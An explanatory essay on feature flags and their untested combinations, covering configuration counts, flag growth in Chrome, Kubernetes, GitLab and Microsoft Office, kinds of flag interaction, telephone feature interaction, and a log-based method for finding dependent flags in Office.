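# Untested combinations of feature flags, in software and in AI agents

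## Feature flags, configurations and how their number grows

A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of a program's behaviour on or off while the program runs, without anyone installing new code. Developers also call it a feature toggle or a feature gate. In the code it is little more than an if-statement. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, use the example of a search function, which comes out roughly like this:

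```
function search(query) {
  if (flagIsOn("new-search")) {
    return newSearch(query);
  } else {
    return oldSearch(query);
  }
}
```

The program contains both searches. Every time someone searches, it looks up the current value of `new-search` and runs one or the other. The value is usually stored outside the code, in a file, a database or a configuration server, so an operator can change it without editing the program. Simple flags have one value for everybody. Others have different values for different users, so two people using the same program at the same time can run different code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a team that switches a new algorithm on for a random 1% of users and keeps the old one for the rest.

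Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues date the first use of if-statements as flags for continuous delivery to the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2009. Continuous delivery is the practice of keeping software fit for release at any time. Flags now have several uses, and Hodgson's four categories cover most of them. Release flags hide unfinished work, so a team can keep merging half-built code into the shared program and ship it switched off. Experiment flags give different versions to different groups of users so that the team can compare how the groups behave. Operations flags are emergency switches. Hodgson once advised an online retailer that could use them to turn off many non-critical parts of its purchasing flow just before a high-demand product went on sale. Permission flags control which users get which features, such as paying customers or internal testers.

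A release flag is meant to last a week or two, and a permission flag years, but a flag's purpose can change. For *Exploring Differences and Commonalities between Feature Flags and Configuration Options*, Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine experts and heard that teams usually don't track what each flag is for, and that a flag that once hid a new feature may later reserve it for premium customers. Most of the experts also said that developers intend to remove old flags but rarely do so consistently. So flags accumulate. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reports 155 active flags in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and 403 in the development platform GitLab.

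### Configurations and interactions

A configuration assigns a value to every flag. In a program with three flags, "on, off, on" is a configuration. A t-way combination fixes the values of t flags and leaves the rest open. "Flag 1 on, flag 3 off" is a two-way combination, and it occurs in two configurations of the three-flag program, one with flag 2 on and one with flag 2 off.

Two flags interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, the new search might add 20 milliseconds to a page when image previews are off and 300 when they are on, though perhaps nobody would call that a bug. Meinicke and colleagues point out that many interactions are deliberate, with developers giving one feature priority over another where both apply.

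An interaction failure depends on two or more particular settings and appears only when all of them are present. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that reads a pressure and a volume. The faulty code runs only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, so neither low pressure nor high volume causes the failure alone. Feature flags can interact in the same way. If a program fails only when flags A and B are both on, a tester who tries each flag with the other off will see it work both times. A program that crashes whenever A is on has an ordinary fault, even though it also crashes when both flags are on.

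### Counting the combinations

One on/off flag gives two configurations. A second flag can be on or off in each of those, which makes four, and a third makes eight. Each new flag doubles the total, so n flags give 2^n configurations.

The number of pairs of flags grows far more slowly. Each of the n flags can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair can take four value combinations: both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on. We call each of these a pair-value.

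Twenty on/off flags have 2^20 = 1,048,576 configurations. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a machine that tested one configuration a minute without stopping would need about two years to test them all. The same flags form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible on/off settings, which gives 760 pair-values in total.

| Two-way flags | Configurations | Time at one test a minute | Pairs | Pair-values |
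|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 45 | 180 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 190 | 760 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,000 years | 435 | 1,740 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 2 million years | 780 | 3,120 |

The number of configurations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Adding a 21st flag creates 20 new pairs, one with each existing flag, and over a million new configurations.

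The number of t-way combinations is 2^t times the number of ways to choose t flags out of n, which is still countable when t is small. For 20 flags, there are 9,120 three-way combinations and 77,520 four-way ones. A single run covers many combinations at once. For example, one configuration of 20 flags sets both flags in each of the 190 pairs, so it covers 190 two-way combinations. This is the basis of covering arrays, which are lists of configurations chosen so that every t-way combination appears at least once.

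A tester without such a list might start from today's settings and flip one flag at a time, which takes 21 runs for 20 flags. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues calculated how much this covers in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. The starting run covers one pair-value for each of the 190 pairs. Flipping a flag changes its pairing with the 19 others, so each flip adds 19 new pair-values and 20 flips add 380. The total is 570 out of 760, or three quarters, and this fraction is the same for any number of flags. The missing quarter is every case where both flags of a pair differ from their starting values. If all the flags are off at the start, no run has two flags on together, so the tests miss failures like the pressure-and-volume one.

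The flags so far have had two values each, but many flags have more. OpenFeature's *Glossary*, part of an open specification for flag software, allows flags to hold text or structured data, and gives the example of a flag for the order of headers with three variants: standard, reverse and wonky. The number of configurations is the product of the number of values each flag can take. In their NIST guide, Kuhn and colleagues calculate this for an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. These five settings give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 platforms. If five of the 20 flags above gain a third value, the number of configurations rises from about one million to about eight million, and the testing time rises from two years to fifteen. The number of pair-values rises from 760 to 960.

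Program versions increase the total further. Companies often have several versions live at once, because some customers or machines have not updated yet, and a test on one version does not show what the same flags do on another. Three live versions with the same 20 flags make over three million cases, which would take six years to test at one a minute. Usually the versions have different flags. Tërnava reproduces the definition of one Kubernetes flag, AnyVolumeDataSource, which is on by default and locked on in version 1.33, with a comment scheduling its removal for version 1.36. When the flags differ, each version adds its own power of two to the total. When two programs with flags communicate, their counts multiply. A phone app with ten flags and a server with ten more have 2^20 joint configurations, even if different teams own them.

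A flag can also change its meaning between versions. In 2012, developers at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reused an old flag when they updated their order router. This activated functionality that had been unused for eight years. They noticed the wrong behaviour within two minutes but took 45 minutes to stop the system. By then the firm had lost nearly $400 million, according to Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues; Hodgson puts the loss at $460 million.

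### Two kinds of independence

Meinicke and colleagues write that 320 independent on-off options give more configurations (2^320, or about 2 × 10^96) than there are atoms in the universe. They later report that their interviewees regard most of their flags as independent, but in a different sense. The calculation assumes independent settings, which means that anyone can set each option without regard to the others. The interviewees are describing independent effects, which means that the features behind the flags do not affect each other.

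The number of possible configurations grows exponentially when settings are independent, and a rule that ties two settings together reduces it. In the Linux kernel, for example, the option for debugging power management depends on the option for power management itself, so the two have three permitted states instead of four. Kernel developers write down many such rules, but developers who use feature flags mostly do not. Almost all the people Meinicke and colleagues interviewed said dependencies among flags were rare. The interviewees' systems usually do not define any combination as invalid, which leaves all 2^n combinations possible.

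The growth in the number of configurations would not be a problem for testing if flags had independent effects. If no flag changes what any other flag does, it is enough to see each flag once on and once off. Two runs would then be enough for 20 flags, one with every flag off and one with every flag on. Weaker forms of independence help nearly as much. Suppose the 20 flags fall into five groups of four and interact only within their group. Each group has 16 states, and a single run can put all five groups into a new state at once, so 16 runs cover every combination of flags that can interact. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the largest group and hardly at all on the total number of flags.

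The arithmetic is much clearer than the extent to which real flags have independent effects. Hodgson says that most flags will not interact, so testing every combination is unnecessary, but he gives no figures. The interviewees mostly agreed. All accepted that flags can interact, and most had at least one story about it, but they thought it rare. Meinicke and colleagues are more sceptical and write that features are rarely truly independent. *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* reports in its abstract a lack of knowledge about whether and how flags interact.

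The practitioners' belief deserves some weight because they change flags on live systems all the time, and frequent interaction failures would be hard to miss. It would deserve more if they had looked for such failures. None of the nine had a strategy for testing across the whole range of configurations, and they could not have seen failures in combinations they never ran.

It also matters who sets the flags, because the number of configurations in use can be much smaller than the number possible. Meinicke and colleagues cite Hewlett-Packard's printer firmware, which had over 2,000 on-off flags, while the company released only around 100 distinct printers and tested each one before release. Faults that occur only in the unused configurations hurt no one. By contrast, a website that assigned each of a million users by coin toss to one side or the other of each of 20 experiments would run,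 on average, about 645,000 different configurations at once, more than half of them for exactly one person. No test team could try them all beforehand, so the site would depend almost entirely on the experiments having independent effects.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools (functions such as reading a file or searching the web) and acts on the results. Anthropic's *Tools*, a documentation page for the company's hosted agents, lists eight built-in tools, each with its own on-off setting, which makes 256 possible sets. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, a developer can also attach up to 20 outside servers, whose tools have their own switches. Each tool can be switched on or off independently, but its effects may well depend on which other tools are on, because what one tool returns is part of the model's input when it calls the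 next.

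## How many flags large programs carry and which settings are tested

The arithmetic so far used 20 flags, but large programs have hundreds or thousands. The longest record of them comes from Google's Chrome browser. Google builds Chrome from the open-source project Chromium, so outside researchers can read the code and count its flags.

### Flags in Chrome

In *Feature toggles*, Rahman, Querel and colleagues (2016) tracked Chrome's flags through more than 30 successive releases. The number of flags grew roughly linearly, according to the summary in *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021). The number fell only once, when Chrome's developers ran a campaign to remove old flags, then kept rising. Half of the flags survived more than 12 releases, which took well over a year because Chrome had a new release about every six weeks at the time. Of the flags meant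 to be short-lived, 53% stayed in the code for more than 10 releases.

Only about 3% of flag changes came in the weeks when the team was stabilising a release, so the flags were nearly settled by the time of the last tests. For at least 30% of the flags, developers copied the value into a variable and checked the variable later, instead of checking the flag in an if-statement. This makes it harder to tell from the code where a flag takes effect.

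*The modular and feature toggle architectures of Google Chrome* (Rahman, Rigby and Shihab, 2019) maps where each feature's code sits in the browser. Nobody had an up-to-date map of Chrome's modules, so the researchers drew one by hand from the documentation and source code for each of four major releases, and marked every place where the program uses a flag. The maps show which modules each feature spans and which features each module contains. Features often span several modules, and the mapping between features and modules changes from release to release.

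The shortcut of testing flags in separate groups works only if no flag affects anything outside its group. Chrome's modules can't simply be used as these groups, because a feature that spans three modules can interact with other features in all three. A team that worked out the groups for one release would have to check them again for the next. The map shows where interactions could happen, not how many there are, because two features can share a module without affecting each other.

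By 2023 Chromium had about 3,100 flags in 38 components, according to Rahman's *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns*, an early report on how developers write code around flags. It covers three common patterns, which Rahman also discussed with 15 Google developers. A nested flag sits inside code that another flag controls, and in the median case five files share it. A spread flag appears in more than one component, typically two. A dead flag no longer does anything useful, and the leftovers average four lines of code. Such leftovers can still do harm, and Knight Capital's loss also began with an old flag that was still in the code. Rahman, Fei and colleagues (2025) treat these patterns as possible warning signs of poor code and have built a tool that looks for them in several programming languages.

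On October 14, 2026, Chromium defined 4,824 feature flags, more than one and a half times the 2023 figure, though the two counts may follow different rules. *These are the 1,554 command line switches and 4,824 feature flags* (peter.sh, 2026) lists them all by name, along with 1,554 switches that users can set when starting the browser from a command line. Some names appear twice, so the list is slightly too long. Many flags also apply to only one operating system. For example, AcceleratedVideoDecodeLinux does nothing on Windows. No single copy of Chrome therefore has 2^4,824 configurations, but even if nine tenths of the flags were excluded for such reasons, the remaining 482 would allow about 10^145 configurations.

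### How Chromium adds, sets and removes flags

Chromium's flag guarding guidelines help explain the growth. Developers must put a flag on every feature launch where feasible, on every addition or removal of a web platform API (a function that websites can call), on very large structural changes, and on rewrites of code that has broken easily in the past. Even a one-line edit needs a flag if it could make the browser slower or less stable. Developers who are still unsure after asking a technical lead should "just use a flag".

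Simple renamings need no flag, and neither do small optimisations in parts of the browser with their own large test suites. Some changes to basic data structures are also exempt because the code could hardly support the old and new versions side by side. The guidelines also rule out a flag for every bug fix because this would not scale.

These flags are meant to end outages quickly. If a new feature crashes the browser, Google can turn it off from a server without waiting for everyone to install a new version. For any one feature, this is safer than having no flag. But the developer who adds the flag has no reason to think about how it combines with the other 4,823 flags. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) found that defects in open-source projects increased after the projects adopted flags. This is weak evidence that flags cause defects,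 since a project may adopt flags just when it is growing fast, but it shows that flags don't guarantee fewer defects.

Under the guidelines, developers should remove a new flag one or two milestones (numbered versions of Chrome) after launch, but in practice removal has been slower. In March 2024 Baron (2024), in *RuntimeEnabledFeatures flags that we might be able to remove*, updated a spreadsheet of flags whose features had already shipped, adding those from versions 121 and 122. Chromium flags also have expiry versions, and developers can restore an expired flag during a grace period of two milestones.

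Google controls many of Chrome's flags through a server-side system called Finch. Chrome regularly downloads a configuration file that can turn features on or off. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, Chrome sends its version number and operating system when it requests the file, then uses a random number stored on the device to assign itself to a group. This allows staged rollouts, in which Google turns a feature on for a small share of browsers and gradually increases that share.

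Developers can leave a feature off in the code and use Finch to turn it on from the server, or turn it on in the code and use Finch to turn it off in an emergency. But Finch doesn't reach everyone. Some companies, for instance, have a policy that blocks it on their employees' machines. If a feature is on in the code and turns out to be faulty, those machines never receive the instruction to turn it off. Google therefore prefers to start with risky features off. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) describes this approach for a change in how Chrome reads drop-down menus on web pages, which could have broken existing sites.

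However, Chromium discourages percentage rollouts for most changes that web developers can see, because a site that breaks for only some visitors is hard to repair when it works on the developer's own machine. These changes normally go to everyone on the test versions of Chrome, then to everyone on the stable version, and Finch can switch them off in an emergency.

As a result, two people with the same version of Chrome on the same operating system can have different configurations, and neither can easily tell. Google advises anyone who suspects an experiment is causing a problem to open Chrome's version page, copy a long coded list called "Active Variations" and send it to an engineer, who can decode it. The list helps engineers diagnose a failure that a user has already had, but they can't use it to predict which other combinations will fail.

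### Kubernetes, GitLab and Microsoft Office

Kubernetes and GitLab also have many flags, though neither has Chrome's billions of users. Tërnava traced every flag added or removed in their version histories up to August 2025. Kubernetes had five flags in January 2017 and 155 by the end of that period. GitLab added its first flag in July 2020 and had 403 five years later.

Kubernetes and GitLab developers regularly remove flags, but they add them faster. Kubernetes developers added 5.85 flags a month and removed 4.35, so additions exceeded removals by about 35%. GitLab developers added 55.52 a month and removed 49.00, so additions exceeded removals by about 13%.

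The Kubernetes totals overcount both additions and removals. On three occasions developers reformatted or re-sorted their list of flags, and the search counted many existing flags as removed and added again. These events account for 211 of the 603 recorded additions. If they account for the same number of removals, 392 additions and 237 removals remain, and additions exceed removals by about 65%. The net growth from zero to 155 flags doesn't change. For GitLab, the average growth rate overstates recent growth. Tërnava calculates net growth of about 79 flags a year, but GitLab already had 335 flags by the end of 2020, after a migration that added 222 at once. The daily average number of flags over the whole period is 394, so the total has been fairly level since the end of 2020.

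Tërnava also measured how long flags last, using the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts a flag still in use as having lasted at least until the end of the study. Averaging only the removed flags would give too low a figure, because it would leave out the flags still in use, which include the oldest. By this estimate, half of Kubernetes's flags last at least 734 days and half of GitLab's last at least 185. Both figures equal about six releases, since GitLab has a new release every month and Kubernetes only every few months. Chrome's flags in the 2016 study lasted about twice as many releases.

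Some flags will probably never be removed. Eight in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab are older than any flag that either project has removed. One of the eight, HPAScaleToZero, was still in alpha, the first of three release stages, after more than six years.

Smaller projects show a similar pattern. Hoyos and colleagues examined 12 open-source Python projects and found that developers removed three quarters of the flag code within 49 weeks. They also surveyed 61 practitioners, and about 5% said they keep emergency switches for long periods or don't remove flags at all.

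Removing flags quickly may not keep their number low if developers also add them quickly. The number of flags in a program is roughly the number added each month times the number of months each one stays. GitLab's flags last a quarter as long as those of Kubernetes, but its developers add almost ten times as many, so GitLab has more flags at any moment.

Commercial companies report larger totals. The online retailer Wayfair has more than 10,000 active flags, spread over many services and applications. *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder et al., 2022) reports about 12,000 flags in Office. It gives the number of "testable combinations" as 7.2 × 10^7, but this is the number of pairs of flags (12,000 × 11,999/2 = 71,994,000). The number of configurations is 2^12,000, or about 10^3,612.

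| Program | Flags | Pairs of flags | Configurations, if all flags are two-way and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, 2025 | 155 | 11,935 | about 10^46 |
| GitLab, 2025 | 403 | 81,003 | about 10^121 |
| Chromium, 2026 | 4,824 | about 11.6 million | about 10^1,452 |
| Microsoft Office, 2022 | 12,000 | about 72 million | about 10^3,612 |

Confusing the last two columns, pairs and configurations, makes the problem look far more manageable than it is. A large company could conceivably test all 72 million pairs, especially since each run covers every pair in one of its four settings. Nobody will test all 10^3,612 configurations, even with faster machines.

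### Which configurations teams test

No team can test every combination of flags, so each has to choose which to test. Hodgson recommends testing the configuration the team expects to have in production after the next release, with the new flags on, and the fallback configuration, with those flags off. He adds that many teams also run some tests with every flag on to catch problems in unfinished features early.

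If a program has 20 flags, with eight on in production, two about to launch and ten hiding unfinished work, Hodgson's three configurations cover 372 of the 760 pair-values, or just under half. Flipping one flag at a time would cover three quarters, but it would take 21 runs, most of them testing settings that no user is about to have. Hodgson's configurations follow the team's plans, which seems right if the plans hold. But none of them turns off any of the eight flags already on in production, so an operator who uses one of those flags as an emergency switch during an outage puts every user into an untested configuration.

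How much untested combinations matter depends on how often flags interact. Hodgson's view that most flags don't interact matches the experience of Neely and Stolt, who described the software company Rally's move to continuous delivery in 2013. Hoyos and colleagues report that flags at Rally rarely overlapped, so the team saw little need to test every combination as long as it knew which of the tested paths was on in production. Schröder and colleagues disagree in the case of Office. They analysed logs of when the program looks up each flag and found flags that depend on each other across different source files.

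Both sides may be right, because a larger program has more pairs of flags. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in 10,000 interacts. Kubernetes would then have about one interacting pair among its 155 flags, and its developers could fairly say that flags don't interact. Office would have about 7,200 such pairs, and its average flag would interact with 1.2 others. The real rate could well be lower in larger programs, where many flags belong to parts that have little to do with each other. But the rate would have to be about 77 times lower in Office than in Kubernetes for the average flag to interact with as few others. Teams with a few dozen flags therefore can't infer much from their experience about programs with thousands.

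Chromium's developers keep a file of current field trials, which are the experiments and rollouts that Finch runs. For each trial, they should list the configuration most likely to launch, according to Chromium's *Field Trial Testing Configuration*. Developers' own builds of Chromium use these settings by default, as do the performance tests and several large groups of automated tests, including those that operate the whole browser and those that check whether it follows web standards. The unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, do not use them.

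The choice reasonably forecasts what most people will soon be running. It resembles Hodgson's first configuration, with the next launches already on. But the forecast is not exact. Chromium's file turns on one Android experiment that is marked "Not intended for wide release" in its comment. According to Chromium's notes on the file, the official Chrome that people download doesn't use it unless someone turns it on with a special switch. Official Chrome gets its settings from Finch.

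Hodgson's advice depends on having a single production configuration to test, but Finch produces a great many at once. If 20 independent trials each gave half of all browsers the setting in the test file, only about one browser in a million would have all 20 settings. Nearly all the others would have some new features on and others off. A single run with everything on can't reveal a failure that occurs only when one new feature is on and another is off.

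Chromium's developers had argued in 2018 about a sharper form of this mismatch in Blink, the part of the browser that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. New Blink features marked "stable" are on for everyone, while those marked "experimental" are still in progress and off by default in the stable browser. But the unit tests and layout tests automatically turned on every feature marked "experimental" or "test", so they ran Blink in a state that ordinary users did not have.

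Harrelson (2018), in *"experimental" RuntimeEnabledFeatures in tests*, asked Blink's developers to change this. "We are not testing the code configuration we ship," he wrote, and warned that they could miss bugs as a result, though he wasn't sure he had seen a recent case. He could document wasted work. Twice in a month on his own team, unrelated features changed the behaviour of tests, and developers took a long time to find the cause. Some of the features were abandoned, and turning them off made tests fail. Another developer, Philip Rogers, had just spent several days making new code work with a visual effect called backdrop-filter, without realising that it was only partly built and that nobody was working on it.

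Harrelson proposed three remedies. Blink could test only the features it shipped, turn a feature on in the tests only in the version that would ship it, or separate the "test" status from the "experimental" one so that developers could choose for each feature. He preferred combining the last two, and most people who replied liked at least one of them.

The objections were about losing tests. Jochen Eisinger pointed out that the existing arrangement ran the whole test suite against each experimental feature with no extra work. Without it, he said, the team would not have the resources to duplicate every test for every feature, and more things would break at random when a feature shipped. Separate test suites for each feature already existed, but Stefan Zager expected that making one for every unshipped feature would greatly increase the number of tests. He suggested a single extra suite with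 all the experimental features on at once. Morten Stenshorne complained that the existing suites were already too slow, with one batch of 215 tests running in a single process.

Daniel Ehrenberg described a less demanding method from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8's developers had also once run a standard set of language tests with all experimental features on, but had since switched to turning on only the experimental features each test needs. The number of tests stays the same, and features get tested before they are finished. But a test that needs one experimental feature now runs without the others, so the method loses the old arrangement's one advantage, an accidental check on how these features behave together.

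A month later Ned Nguyen, from the team that runs Chrome's automated tests, took on the problem, with a target of early 2019. In the meantime Harrelson asked for volunteers to go through the list of flags and remove from the tests any features that were abandoned or far from shipping.

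## How one flag changes the effect of another

As far as Harrelson's team knew, the features that changed its tests had nothing to do with the code under test. Flags can affect each other in at least five ways, and some are much easier to see in the code than others.

### Five kinds of interaction

One flag can decide whether the program reads another at all:

```
if (flagIsOn("new-search")) {
  if (flagIsOn("image-previews")) {
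    showPreviews();
  }
}
```

When `new-search` is off, the program never reaches the line that reads `image-previews`, so that flag has no effect. A single condition such as `A && B` works the same way in most programming languages, because the program doesn't check B if A is off. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this a control dependency in *Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems*. The two flags produce three different behaviours instead of four, so a tester who knows about the dependency has less to test. Without that knowledge, a tester may try `image-previews` with `new-search` off, see no failure and mark the feature as tested, although its code never ran.

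Two flags can also change the same piece of data:

```
results = 20;
if (flagIsOn("short-pages")) { results = 10; }
if (flagIsOn("wide-screen")) { results = results * 2; }
```

With both flags off, the page lists 20 results. Turning on `short-pages` alone gives 10, and `wide-screen` alone gives 40. With both on, the page lists 20 again, as if neither flag were on. If someone swaps the last two lines, the page lists 10 with both flags on. Here the lines are next to each other, but in a large program they may be in different files that different teams own.

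A flag can also supply the default value of another:

```
previews = storedValue("image-previews");
if (previews == null) {
  previews = flagIsOn("new-search");
}
```

Unless someone sets `image-previews` explicitly, it takes the value of `new-search`, so turning on the new search also turns on the previews. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, where the folder for transaction records defaults to the folder for name tables. They also found programs that overwrite values that users have set. For example, YARN, which shares out a cluster's machines among jobs, replaces the HDFS setting for retrying failed connections with its own. Users who don't know this can't understand why their value has no effect.

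A fourth possibility is that one flag hides a fault in the code behind another:

```
if (flagIsOn("trim-spaces")) { query = trim(query); }
if (flagIsOn("new-search")) { return newSearch(query); }
```

Suppose `newSearch` crashes on any query that begins with a space. While `trim-spaces` is on, no such query reaches it. The crash appears when someone turns `trim-spaces` off, perhaps months later and for an unrelated reason. That person will probably look for the fault in the wrong place. A bug in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stayed hidden in a similar way.

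Finally, a flag's meaning can depend on which version of the program reads it:

```
// version 1
if (flagIsOn("fast-route")) { oldRouter(order); }

// version 2
if (flagIsOn("fast-route")) { newRouter(order); }
```

While both versions are in use, the same switch starts different code on different machines.

Chen and colleagues found 521 dependencies between settings in 16 cloud and data-centre systems. They searched the manuals and parameter descriptions and checked each candidate against the source code, which took two people six months. About half of the dependencies, 263, were control dependencies. In another 163, one setting's value limits the values that another can sensibly take. In 56, one setting supplies another's default, and in 16, one setting overwrites another. In the remaining 23, the program uses several settings, such as a network address and a port number, in the same operation.

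These are configuration options in general, many of them numeric, so the proportions may differ for feature flags. The search also relied on the documentation and was not designed to find hidden faults or changes of meaning between versions. Chen and colleagues then built a tool that follows each setting through the code, and ran it on the eight systems in their sample from the Hadoop family of data-processing software. It found 275 of the 313 dependencies they already knew of in those systems, and 448 more that the documentation did not mention.

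Some dependencies involve more than two settings. In the database HBase, one time limit must be at least the sum of three other intervals, two of which belong to a separate project, HDFS. If the limit is too short, HBase's recovery procedure goes into an endless loop. Each of the four values can look reasonable alone, and neither program checks the sum.

### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone engineers met this problem long before anyone used feature flags. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), computer-controlled switches made optional features possible in the 1960s, and customers could subscribe to the ones they wanted. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues explain in their research review, *Feature interaction* (2002), that developers usually built and tested each feature separately. Problems arose when one customer had several features.

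Suppose Alice subscribes to call waiting and to call forwarding when busy. She is on the phone when a second call arrives. Call waiting should play a tone so that she can switch to the new caller. Forwarding should send the new caller to her colleague. Both features respond to a busy line, and the switch can't do both things with one call. A developer might settle the matter like this:

```
if (lineIsBusy) {
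  if (flagIsOn("call-waiting")) {
    playTone();
  } else if (flagIsOn("forward-when-busy")) {
    forwardCall();
  }
}
```

| Call waiting | Forwarding when busy | What happens to the second caller |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Hears the busy signal |
| On | Off | Waits while Alice hears a tone |
| Off | On | Reaches the colleague |
| On | On | Waits while Alice hears a tone; forwarding never happens |

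Each feature works when tested with the other off. With both on, nothing crashes, but Alice doesn't get the forwarding she pays for. If the developer reverses the order, she loses call waiting instead. A patent document from the European Patent Office describes the same conflict between two commercial BT services, Call Waiting and CallMinder, a messaging service that took incoming calls whenever the line was busy.

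A fixed priority makes the outcome predictable, but somebody still has to decide which feature should come first. Zave argues that the right choice often depends on what people want. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and has moved to Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol. If Carol is Bob's secretary and Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, the call should not go on to Carol. The settings are identical in both cases, so testing the software alone can't show which result is correct.

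Zave also objects that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad. A personal directory that changes "555 0123" into "Alice" when she calls interacts usefully with caller identification.

The features in conflict may belong to different people. In an example from Calder and colleagues, Alice has blocked her own phone from calling Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, either her block or his forwarding fails. Zave describes a related case in which two features use the same data, the caller's address. Carol blocks calls from Alice, but Bob's forwarding feature replaces Alice's address with his own, so her call gets past the block. Neither Bob nor Carol has chosen a faulty setting, and neither can see the other's.

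By 2002 engineers had spent at least a decade working on ways to find such conflicts. Calder and colleagues thought this work had greatly improved understanding of the problem, but most experiments had tested methods on conflicts already known to the researchers. Companies rarely published the methods they used. The most popular approach was filtering, in which a quick check discards combinations unlikely to conflict so that experts can focus on the rest. About a decade later, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* that researchers still knew too little about which kinds of interaction occur in real systems.

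### Finding dependent flags in Microsoft Office

In *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022) developed what amounts to a filter for the roughly 12,000 flags in Office. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, where they had seen many undocumented, untested interactions cause trouble. Office's code is hard to analyse directly because it uses many programming languages and many ways of defining a flag, so they used its logs instead.

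Every time Office reads a flag, it records the time, the flag and the value. The researchers wanted to find pairs of flags, A and B, where the value of A determines whether Office reads B. If the code reads B only when A is on, then B should appear in the logs shortly after A, and only in sessions where A was on.

The method first moves a short time window along each log and counts which flag readings fall inside it together. It counts "A on, then B" separately from "A off, then B", and it records the order because a flag can't control one that the program read earlier.

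The next step compares the two counts. If B follows A just as reliably whether A is on or off, A does not control B. This comparison needs both values of A. If A is on in every session, we can't tell from the logs what would happen with A off, so the method yields no conclusion.

With perfect logs, one counterexample would be enough to reject a pair. But Office's logs contain lost and duplicated entries, readings from several program versions, and different applications that use the same flag in different ways. A strict rule would throw out real dependencies, so Schröder and colleagues calculate probabilities:

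```
P(B | A = x) = times A = x and B occur together / times A = x occurs
P(A = x | B) = times A = x and B occur together / times B occurs
```

The error score uses two probabilities for each value x of flag A: the chance that Office reads flag B given that A has the value x, and the chance that A had the value x given that Office read B. If A can only be on or off, there are four probabilities. If Office reads B exactly when A is off, the two probabilities for "off" are 1 and the two for "on" are 0. The error score is the average distance of the four observed probabilities from these ideal values.

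In one example based on real data, Office read flag A as off 5,152 times and as on 10,089 times. It read flag B 5,152 times in all. B occurred with "A off" 4,644 times and with "A on" 10 times.

| Probability | Observed | Ideal if A off leads to B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, given A off | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B, given A on | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A off, given B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A on, given B | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

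The average is 0.05, so Office very probably reads B when A is off. The opposite hypothesis, that it reads B when A is on, has an error of 0.95. Two flags that never occur together would have an error of 0.50 on both hypotheses, so an error of about 0.50 is no evidence for either. Schröder and colleagues counted a pair as likely if its error was 0.25 or less and the logs contained at least 100 readings of B and of each value of A.

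They ran this for a week on one platform and one branch of the code, using a one-microsecond window and about 2.5 million flag readings a day from 80,000 sessions. Almost six million pairs of flags occurred together at least once, and 593 pairs, involving 612 flags, passed the test. In one dependency they found, the flag AutoRefresh determines whether the program reads another flag, ShowRefreshBar. The two are in different files, with several function calls between them.

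To check the results, the researchers chose 200 pairs with a wide range of scores and looked for each dependency in the source code. They confirmed 56 of the 62 checked pairs that had passed the test, which gives the paper's figure of 90% precision. Because this sample is small and wasn't picked at random, the share among all 593 could be somewhat different. It could also be higher, since the researchers counted a pair as false if they couldn't establish the link after about 15 minutes.

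Nobody knows how many dependencies the method missed, because Office has no complete list to compare with. A one-microsecond window will miss dependencies between flags that Office reads seconds apart, for example before and after a user pastes something. The method also needs to see both values of a flag. This is a more serious limitation, because the logs contain the least information about settings that nobody has tried, which is where undiscovered interactions are most likely.

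The 612 flags form 146 separate clusters. Of these, 79 are pairs, 35 are stars in which one parent flag controls several others, and a few are chains or triangles. One cluster has 102 flags and is almost a star.

Clusters like these could greatly reduce testing, since separate clusters can share the same runs. The 102-flag cluster has 2^102 configurations, about 5 × 10^30, but three runs would be enough if it were a perfect star and its members had no other effect on each other. One run would have the parent set so that Office skips the other flags. The other two would have the parent set the opposite way, one with all the other flags on and one with them all off.

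That condition is strong, because the method detects only control dependencies. In the `short-pages` example, the program reads both flags regardless of their values, so the method would classify them as unrelated even though they change the same number. It would miss the hidden crash behind `trim-spaces` for the same reason. Schröder and colleagues suggest testing flags independently if they don't occur together in the logs. This would remove most of the testing work, but it could not find an interaction between, say, two flags whose code writes to the same file a minute apart.

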